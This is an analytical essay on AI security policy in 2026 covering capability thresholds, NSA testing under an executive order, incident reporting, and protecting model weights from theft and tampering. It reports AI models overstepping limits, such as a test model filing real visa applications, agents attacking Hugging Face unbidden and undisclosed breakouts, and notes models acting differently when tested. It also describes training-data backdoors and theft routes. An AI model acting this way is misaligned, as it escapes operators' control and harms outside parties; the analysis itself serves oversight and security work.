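Only one randomised trial has tested this directly in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested 153 novices on a series of tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with nearly 7% of the others, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat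 better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about small effects, because only nine people in the whole study completed the sequence, and it provides no evidence about trained biologists or the stronger models released since. The argument for guarding biological capabilities therefore depends more on the size of the possible harm than on any demonstrated ability. Delaying access to these capabilities would also have to last longer to be worthwhile than it would for software, because a new virus can't be fixed everywhere with an update, and vaccines and better screening of DNA orders take much longer.

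With AI that speeds up AI research, the main concern is the advantage it gives its owner, who can benefit without releasing the model. Limits on release would not reduce that advantage, but protection against theft would matter a great deal, because a thief could use the model to build better ones. If the leader's AI speeds up its research, each month of delay could widen its lead over followers, and a restriction meant to give defenders time would also strengthen one company or country.

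The public evidence for this is indirect. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that models can complete. According to UK AISI, METR's results imply that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. But writing software is only one part of research. Someone also has to choose worthwhile questions and recognise when a result is wrong, and access to computing power can limit progress however quickly the code is written.

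### How capability thresholds fail

Developers try to settle some of these questions in advance by setting capability thresholds, stated levels of ability that trigger extra testing, protection or limits on release. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the highest cyber level, called Critical, if it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model in September 2026. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, the Zero Energy results support that rating because the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

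A threshold that applies only on release does not cover harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, or any use of the model inside the company. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest a quarterly government survey of developers' most capable models, including those they have deployed only internally. The results of a single test before release can also go out of date. The May version of Mythos finished The Last Ones twice as often as the April version, though both had the same name.

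Thresholds can also be too narrow. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos did about as well as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's apprentice-level exercises. A threshold based on those exercises would have treated all three models alike and missed Mythos's ability to complete a long attack. Results also depend on how much computing a test allows. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, on each short task so that it can compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. On The Last Ones it allows 100 million, and performance was still rising at that limit.

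A test may become too easy for AI models soon after researchers build it. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends and solved nearly all of UK AISI's longest tasks, so the institute could no longer measure their abilities precisely. Another test, Zero Energy, took five months to build. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt.

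Memorization can also distort results. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, it drew on code memorized in training in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A high score may therefore overstate a model's skill with unfamiliar software. A perfect score on an easy test has a different limitation, since it establishes only a minimum level of ability. UK AISI plans to strengthen Zero Energy and to start some attempts outside the network, which would test whether models can also break in.

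## Intelligence agencies as testers and overseers of AI models

UK AISI's tests can show how well a model hacks, but someone still has to decide which results warrant special treatment. In the United States, the director of the NSA became responsible for that decision in June 2026, and since October the Director of National Intelligence has led a task force on AI policy in general.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

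In section 3 of the order, which contains the rules on new models, the White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access. They had to consult NIST, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy for the president.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Hickok (2026) criticised the scheme in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepted one reason for keeping its benchmark secret: adversaries could otherwise work out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, whether deliberately or by accident.

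The threshold is the level of cyber ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both. Hickok reads it as giving the director the final say on individual models. A developer that disagrees has no right of appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

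Developers can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". If a developer starts with a restricted preview, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the 30 days would end before the preview began, perhaps long before the public could use the model, though news reports often describe the period as a month's wait before public release.

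The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. A bank or software company that gets a new model early can repair its systems before its competitors do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to nearly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to the defence news site SOFX. Developers are least likely to choose rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities themselves, but in a separate section of the order, Trump told CISA to help these organisations obtain cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

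Officials may not use section 3 of the order to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) highlights this limit in its summary of the order. But the limit applies only to powers drawn from that section. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's newest models, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

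In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears, an executive at the software security company Black Duck, called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress", because no existing security law clearly lets the government compel a company to submit a model. He may well be right about testing. But the export ban made declining a test riskier, because a company that declined could still lose the right to sell its model freely.

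An earlier draft of the executive order gave the government a much longer period of early access to AI models. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences, one of them the length of early access. SOFX reports that Trump put off signing in May because he feared that a 90-day review would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

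The change from 90 days to 30 matters a great deal to a developer, because a rival can sometimes match a new model within weeks, as OpenAI did with Mythos. It also gives officials two months less to find and fix flaws before anyone else has the model. The shorter period is easier to justify in a voluntary scheme, since few companies would volunteer to wait 90 days.

### A confidential framework

The framework was due on 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that a White House official said the work had finished on schedule, but that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them on 4 August. More than ten companies sent representatives to that meeting. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that participants were still discussing afterwards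 whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

In September the text of the White House framework for testing AI models was still secret. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who had taken part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the text. A small developer that missed the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to join without being able to read the terms.

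OpenAI is the clearest case of a company taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra although it didn't have to, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was in talks with developers, but he did not name them or confirm that any had provided an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026).

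As of early December, officials do not appear to have publicly designated any model as covered. GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious candidate, because OpenAI gave it the company's highest cyber rating. But the threshold is secret, and a model could go through the whole process without the company or officials announcing it.

Developers may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. In late June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case, according to the Yicai report. In the same report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a security risk. Five Democratic senators complained about shifting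 ad hoc instructions and asked for public standards. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted how much machinery the government was building for a formally voluntary scheme.

The companies also disliked the inconsistency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded by proposing an independent body that would give developers a significant say in safety reviews, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, however, predicted that any regulatory regime would be obsolete 48 hours after officials completed it, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

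The rapid improvement of AI models is a good reason to update a benchmark often, but it doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret. Without revealing any test questions, officials could publish how a developer applies, who sees its model and how it can contest a decision. These rules would not go out of date each time a company released a better model.

### Civilian testers and the nuclear laboratories

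Several organisations were already testing AI models when the NSA began. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In his October 2024 memorandum, President Biden told the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear risks. The civilian institute then set up a task force on national security testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and health agencies, so that people with clearances could do the classified work.

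CAISI has also shown that civilians can do serious cyber testing. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of computers the agent could reach. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

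Nuclear weapons are the clearest case for secret testing. American law treats much information about their design as secret from the moment someone creates it, so a company can't lawfully assemble a good set of test questions by itself. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which oversees the weapons laboratories, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. The agency and Anthropic later built a filter to separate dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic said the filter was 96% accurate in early tests, but outsiders cannot examine the secret knowledge behind it.

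UK AISI combines civilian control with intelligence advice. It grew out of a government taskforce whose advisory board included GCHQ director Anne Keast-Butler and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In February 2025, ministers changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and announced that it would work more closely with the defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. A civilian ministry answers for the institute in Parliament, but British intelligence services obtained access to Mythos through the institute, so a developer that deals with UK AISI is not dealing only with civilians.

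| Tester | Main risks examined | How it gets models | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Hacking | Voluntary framework and its own purchases | Almost nothing |
| CAISI | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, foreign models | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open-weight models | Selected reports |
| US nuclear weapons laboratories | Nuclear weapons | Partnerships with developers | Brief summaries |
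| UK AISI | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open-weight models | Detailed results for many models |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the leading American AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms include independent audits and protections against models entering systems unexpectedly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies also accepted scrutiny by their own boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules.

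Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, with Jay Clayton as chairman. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, the head of federal personnel. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes their earlier careers, mostly in law, finance and technology companies. The leaders report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

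Clayton took over the intelligence post only in August, and he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. The accord resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. His appointment may therefore owe as much to his experience with companies as to his access to secrets. But he has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). That view gives him a reason to avoid recommendations that would slow American developers.

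The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to make recommendations on the government's role, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The recommendations are therefore due about 12 February 2027. They are to cover existing laws and possible steps for Congress, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a separate report on biological threats, risks to computer networks and infrastructure, and "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws at the meeting, according to the White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

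The task force has three committees, led by Michael (reporting and response), Kupor (critical infrastructure) and Ferguson (law enforcement). Clayton and Cairncross run a working group on the accord. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports Clayton's view that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The task force itself has no announced power to punish a company.

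The force's most practical task is to make developers report accidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to use a practice form but found the real one when the practice form failed to load. The department processed none of the applications, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. The force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that delay would "not be tolerated".

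On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies defined a "control incident" as a significant action that an AI agent takes without instructions and that breaks the limits set by its operator. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in the National Law Review, explains that an agent's actions count as instructed if an attacker tricks it with hidden commands. The visa applications would probably fit the definition, but a criminal's hijacking of the same model would not. The agencies defined near-misses separately, which should help officials learn from failures that happened to do no harm.

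Michael reported progress on national standards for such reports on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that at the same meeting the task force discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Developers had disclosed several earlier breakouts only weeks or months afterward, and some only after independent researchers found them. A rule that relies on companies to notice and report their own failures would miss some of these cases.

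A laboratory may also hesitate to report to Michael because he is a senior official in the Defense Department, which buys from AI companies and had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Unless the standards limit who may see a report and for what purpose, the department could use a laboratory's frank account of a failure against it in a contract dispute.

On 3 December, members of the force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies agreed to deadlines under the accord. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor whom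 the company chooses and pays has a conflict of interest. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they work to detailed public standards, and a regulator can fine them.

On 5 November, the Justice Department set up a body with a confusingly similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. It is meant to protect American AI from foreign governments, international criminal groups and fraudsters, and will work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It is a law enforcement unit and does not test models.

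### What an intelligence agency can add

American intelligence agencies tested Mythos on real and highly sensitive government systems, whereas UK AISI had only simulated networks to test it on, with no security staff defending them. A civilian institute could not run a test like the American one without the agencies' permission. The agencies also know which flaws foreign services exploit and which defences have failed in practice, so they can judge whether a model has found something new or a trick that attackers already use.

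The NSA's hackers can also interpret borderline results, such as when a model finds a flaw but fails to turn it into a working attack. An experienced attacker can tell whether the missing step would take a specialist an afternoon or hold up most teams for months, and the model is much more dangerous in the first case. Few people outside intelligence agencies and the companies that sell hacking tools have this experience, and a government institute could hardly hire enough of them quickly.

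These advantages support using the NSA's people and information, but they do not settle who should make the final decision. Intelligence staff could design tests for CAISI or work there for a few years, as the cooperation between UK AISI and GCHQ suggests. Supporters of the NSA can reply that divided responsibility takes time, that 30 days is not long, and that the director must already consult CISA and two White House officials before deciding.

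### The conflict over software flaws

A model that finds thousands of software flaws is useful both to the NSA's defenders, who want the flaws repaired, and to its hackers, who want them left open to exploit. During the 30 days of early access, NSA analysts would have the new model before almost any outside defender did.

The order requires "appropriate" conditions on use and confidentiality, but any such conditions are in the secret framework. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the testing programme to collect flaws for attacks. Kosiba has nonetheless linked testing to acquisition. The talks with developers that he described serve both the testing programme and the agency's wish to start using better AI quickly.

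The United States handles a version of this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the government created around 2010. It published a charter for the process in November 2017. When an agency discovers a flaw that is not publicly known, it submits the flaw to an NSA-run secretariat and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest have five working days to support or oppose the recommendation.

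If the agencies disagree, their experts try to reach a compromise. A board then decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. Its members include the Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, as well as the CIA and the Defense Department. The board weighs the intelligence the government could gain from the flaw against the harm attackers could do with it. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the software maker within seven working days. Otherwise, the board must reconsider its decision every year.

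The best-known failure became public before the government published the charter. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, according to the Washington Post. It told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Keeping the flaw secret had seemed worthwhile as long as only the NSA knew about it, but the agency had no sure way to tell when others learned of it.

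It is hard to know how well the process works now. The intelligence director's office counted 39 disclosed flaws for 2023, including 10 that the board had first kept and later reconsidered, so the annual review has some effect. But the government did not publish the number it kept, so outsiders cannot tell what share it disclosed or how serious the remaining flaws were.

The process is also poorly suited to AI testing. The board decides what to do about a flaw, but it has no say over which models the NSA classifies or who gets them first. Its procedure suits tens of cases a year, but a capable model can find thousands of flaws. The charter also allows exceptions when the government has signed a nondisclosure agreement with a private partner. The order makes early access subject to nondisclosure requirements, so flaws found in a developer's unreleased model, or with its help, might fall outside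 the process. The framework could close this gap, but the public would not know whether it had.

The order's clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, is a more promising way to handle the volume of flaws. The Treasury, which has no hacking mission, leads its creation in consultation with the NSA and others. Gold Eagle includes companies that run critical infrastructure and contributors to open-source software, according to Verdict. It is meant to share discoveries and avoid duplicated effort, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Because Gold Eagle deals with flaws that its members choose to bring to it, it cannot show them flaws that an intelligence agency has decided to keep secret.

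Even so, under the older process, a board with several defensive members decides what happens to a flaw and can outvote the NSA, whereas under the order, the same kind of officials only advise the NSA director. A similar board could set the threshold for covered models and review any designation that a developer contested.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

In June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing this to General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. An unnamed official then told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time, WTOP News reported.

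In one account, a commercial product had defeated the country's best defences, while in the other it had produced a list of weaknesses that someone would still have to turn into attacks. The NSA declined to comment, and outsiders cannot examine the test. The same month, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives argued that the Mythos models were good at such work but "not uniquely good", based partly on their own use of other models. They could not compare that experience with the government's evidence.

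UK AISI's published work is easier to correct because readers know how many attempts its testers made, which safeguards they had turned off and what went wrong in the setup. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, could report a precise and unflattering figure for a major company's newest model. The institute publishes these details without releasing instructions that would help an attacker.

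Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Even a developer's engineers may not learn how their model scored if they lack security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related point, objecting to decisions that rest on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The NSA could meet part of this criticism without revealing any test questions by publishing how many models it tested, how long each review took and how many models crossed the threshold.

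### Risks beyond hacking

The order's threshold is based only on cyber ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons. Judging such research requires biologists and public health specialists, and the NSA's skill in breaking into networks is little help.

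Intelligence agencies are also poorly suited to testing for loss of control. The model that filed visa applications had a task to finish and access to the open internet, and it did not need exceptional hacking skill. To test for this kind of behaviour, evaluators have to watch how a model pursues its goals over long periods and whether it acts differently when it seems to know it is being tested. UK AISI and academic groups study these questions, partly in public, and they benefit when others repeat their experiments.

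Biden's division of labour was better on paper, because each specialist agency tested for the risks it understood and the civilian institute dealt with the companies. The 2026 arrangement gives the central role to the agency with the strongest cyber skills and leaves other dangers to older voluntary agreements. That is reasonable as an emergency response to Mythos, but if it became permanent, officials could start to treat a low hacking score as a sign that a model is safe in general.

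### The argument for a civilian evaluator

In March 2025, before the order existed, OpenAI proposed a civilian alternative in comments to the White House. It suggested a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. The partnership would serve as a single "front door" to the government and coordinate expertise from across the security agencies. A company could then negotiate access and confidentiality once, and get classified help without dealing separately with every agency interested in its model.

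OpenAI had a commercial interest in this proposal, because it wanted companies that joined the partnership to gain relief from state AI laws. The structure still has advantages. Having companies deal first with a civilian agency would separate the evaluator from the NSA's interest in buying and using the model. The agency could also bring in biologists and nuclear experts as easily as hackers. After the Astra review, Altman spoke of working closely with the "safety institutes" of the United States, Britain and other countries, which fits the same preference for a civilian agency.

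But a civilian agency is not necessarily independent or open. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. If CAISI was ordered to stop publishing its findings, as reports said, then moving the decision from the NSA to CAISI would have put a civilian agency in charge without telling the public any more about the results. Congress could address this by requiring the evaluator to publish unclassified findings, giving it its own budget for staff with security clearances, and requiring the NSA to provide cyber tests on request.

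## Protecting models from theft, insiders and sabotage

A government can persuade a developer to withhold a dangerous model, but the model can still spread if someone steals a copy. Any restriction on release therefore depends on the developer's security, which has three aims. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or copy something, integrity means that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and availability means that it works when authorised users need it. The White House used the same three terms to define AI security in NSPM-11.

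A spy who copies a model's weights breaches its confidentiality, a saboteur who plants harmful examples in its training data attacks its integrity, and a hacker who wipes the servers it runs on attacks its availability. Measures that protect one of these properties can weaken another. If a developer keeps no spare copy of an encryption key, thieves have no spare to steal, but accidentally losing the key could lock the developer out of its own model permanently.

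### What a thief would want

The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote for the American research organisation RAND. They concentrated on weights because one file contains the results of everything a developer has spent on chips, data and research. They cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would save more than these figures suggest, because they leave out much of the cost of talent and infrastructure, as Nevo pointed out in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*.

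Developers also need to protect their methods, such as better ways to train a model or clean its data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND work to these methods. It cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Stealing weights gives the thief one working model at once, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

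Training data is usually a less attractive target for theft, because much of it comes from public websites or commercial suppliers. Tampering with it is the greater danger.

### Attack routes and attackers

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, then listed 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted them into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as exploiting software flaws or tricking staff into revealing passwords. Others involve bribing employees, bugging rooms, tampering with equipment before delivery or reading the signals that electronic devices give off. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers.

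Many of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. Perfectly secure software, for example, won't stop an engineer who has been bribed.

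The experts scored how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, and RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes for the theft of methods. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, so the table lists only some of the main measures that each level adds to protect weights.

| Level | Attacker | Size of operation | Main measures added |
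|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls and logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Fewer people with access, restricted software for using weights, insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
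| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption while weights are in use, four layers |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated network, supervision of everyone on site, protection equal to that of top-secret material, eight layers |

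The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, but only a handful of the fifth. A laboratory therefore needs level 5 only if its work is among a foreign state's highest priorities, which is more likely for a company close to automating AI research than for one with a good chatbot. RAND was less confident in level 5 than in the other levels. It said a level 4 system can "likely" stop most standard state operations, but that someone could only "plausibly" claim a level 5 system would stop most top-priority ones.

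The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted on limiting access to the weights to a few tens of people at most, which others thought unnecessary or impossible. RAND suspected that its estimates were, if anything, too low, because many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

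### How much a bandwidth cap can do

Large files take time to move, which gives defenders one of their few natural advantages. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (also called weights), stored at one byte each, would take up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would move the file in 14 minutes. If the hardware lets only 10 gigabytes leave each day, the same theft would take 105 days.

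How long the theft takes depends on how compactly the thief can store the model. At half a byte per parameter, which may reduce the model's quality, it takes about 52 days. The time also depends on how many copies the developer keeps. If ten sites each had a copy and a separate daily allowance, an attacker inside all ten could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in ten and a half days.

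Experts disagreed sharply about such caps, and the difference in how much text sites need to send out helps explain why. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so 10 gigabytes is about 2.5 billion tokens, or 2.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. That is plenty for a research team but far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A developer could therefore cap a research site quite tightly, but a public service would need a much higher limit or many separate sites.

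A 105-day delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in that time. RAND reported that most of the skilled, long-running intrusions typical of state hackers go undiscovered for years. A cap on network traffic also does not stop someone from walking out with a storage drive, which is why RAND's higher security levels include device inspections and searches of the premises.

Distillation gets around a cap on outgoing data more easily than weight theft does, because the attacker needs only the model's answers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would make a substantial training set but total only about 4 gigabytes, less than half of one day's allowance, and they would go out as ordinary replies to customers. RAND's third level includes limits on how much any one account can query the model, but the campaigns that American agencies described in September 2026 used intermediaries to hide.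 Distillation is usually a lesser loss than theft of the weights, but it is much harder to prevent without turning customers away.

A method can be short enough to remember, so limits on data traffic would not stop a researcher from taking it to a rival. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 said that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that its central idea could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal methods, including getting researchers to talk at conferences, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know all of it.

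### Hidden tampering

An attacker may do more damage by altering a model than by stealing it, because the victim still trusts the altered model. For example, an attacker can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model with a backdoor could write secure software in every test but insert a flaw when it works on one company's code.

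Tampering with a model's finished weights is fairly easy to detect. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights and check it before each use, since any change to the file would alter the fingerprint. But this check can't detect a backdoor that an attacker created by slipping poisoned examples into the training data, because the backdoor was already in the weights when the developer took the first fingerprint. Engineers can't find it by reading the weights either, and ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the input that triggers it.

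In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that developers hold all outside data in a physically separate area until software has screened it. People would then review suspicious items. The rule covers code, images and prompts as well as training text, because any of them could carry an attack. They concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers and that solving this depends on research breakthroughs. Nobody yet knows how to rule out a well-hidden backdoor. Protection against theft is expensive, but it mostly requires familiar engineering.

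Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misbehaving AI system as a kind of insider, but their draft includes no measures specific to this threat. The danger became real in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without authorisation.

### Specifying the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve security level 5, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. The standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to specify what level 5 would require. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose participants include laboratory executives, chip suppliers and former intelligence officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the group's purpose is to prepare AI developers to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

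In the draft, the developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. This network contains "weight enclaves", small groups of machines with direct access to the protected models. Each enclave must be in a single building and may run only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

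This last rule could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could, for example, carry updates between sites once a day. They have asked other experts whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to use instead.

Chip security is another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the chip. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of these protections depend on a separate processor, and suppliers generally do not promise protection against physical attack. New security features take years to design, so developers that want them by the end of the decade have to ask for them now.

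The task force wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding that they need it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. Both plans aim to make the highest level available without requiring anyone to adopt it yet. This is sensible for buildings and chips, which take years to prepare. It is riskier for secrets, because a foreign intelligence service may obtain a developer's methods while the developer waits for clear evidence of danger.

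There is little public evidence about how secure laboratories are today. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already" have the lower-level measures for protecting methods. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced early limits on outgoing bandwidth, but its standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically targeted the company. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft standard, though this does not mean they endorse it or that their companies comply. The target date of 2028 or 2029 suggests that the people closest to the problem think level 5 is still years away.

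### What only the state can add

Companies can reach the lower security levels with commercially available products and practices. RAND thought that level 5 would probably need help from the national security community, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the same of some measures at levels 4 and 5. The state can supply four kinds of help that a company can't easily buy.

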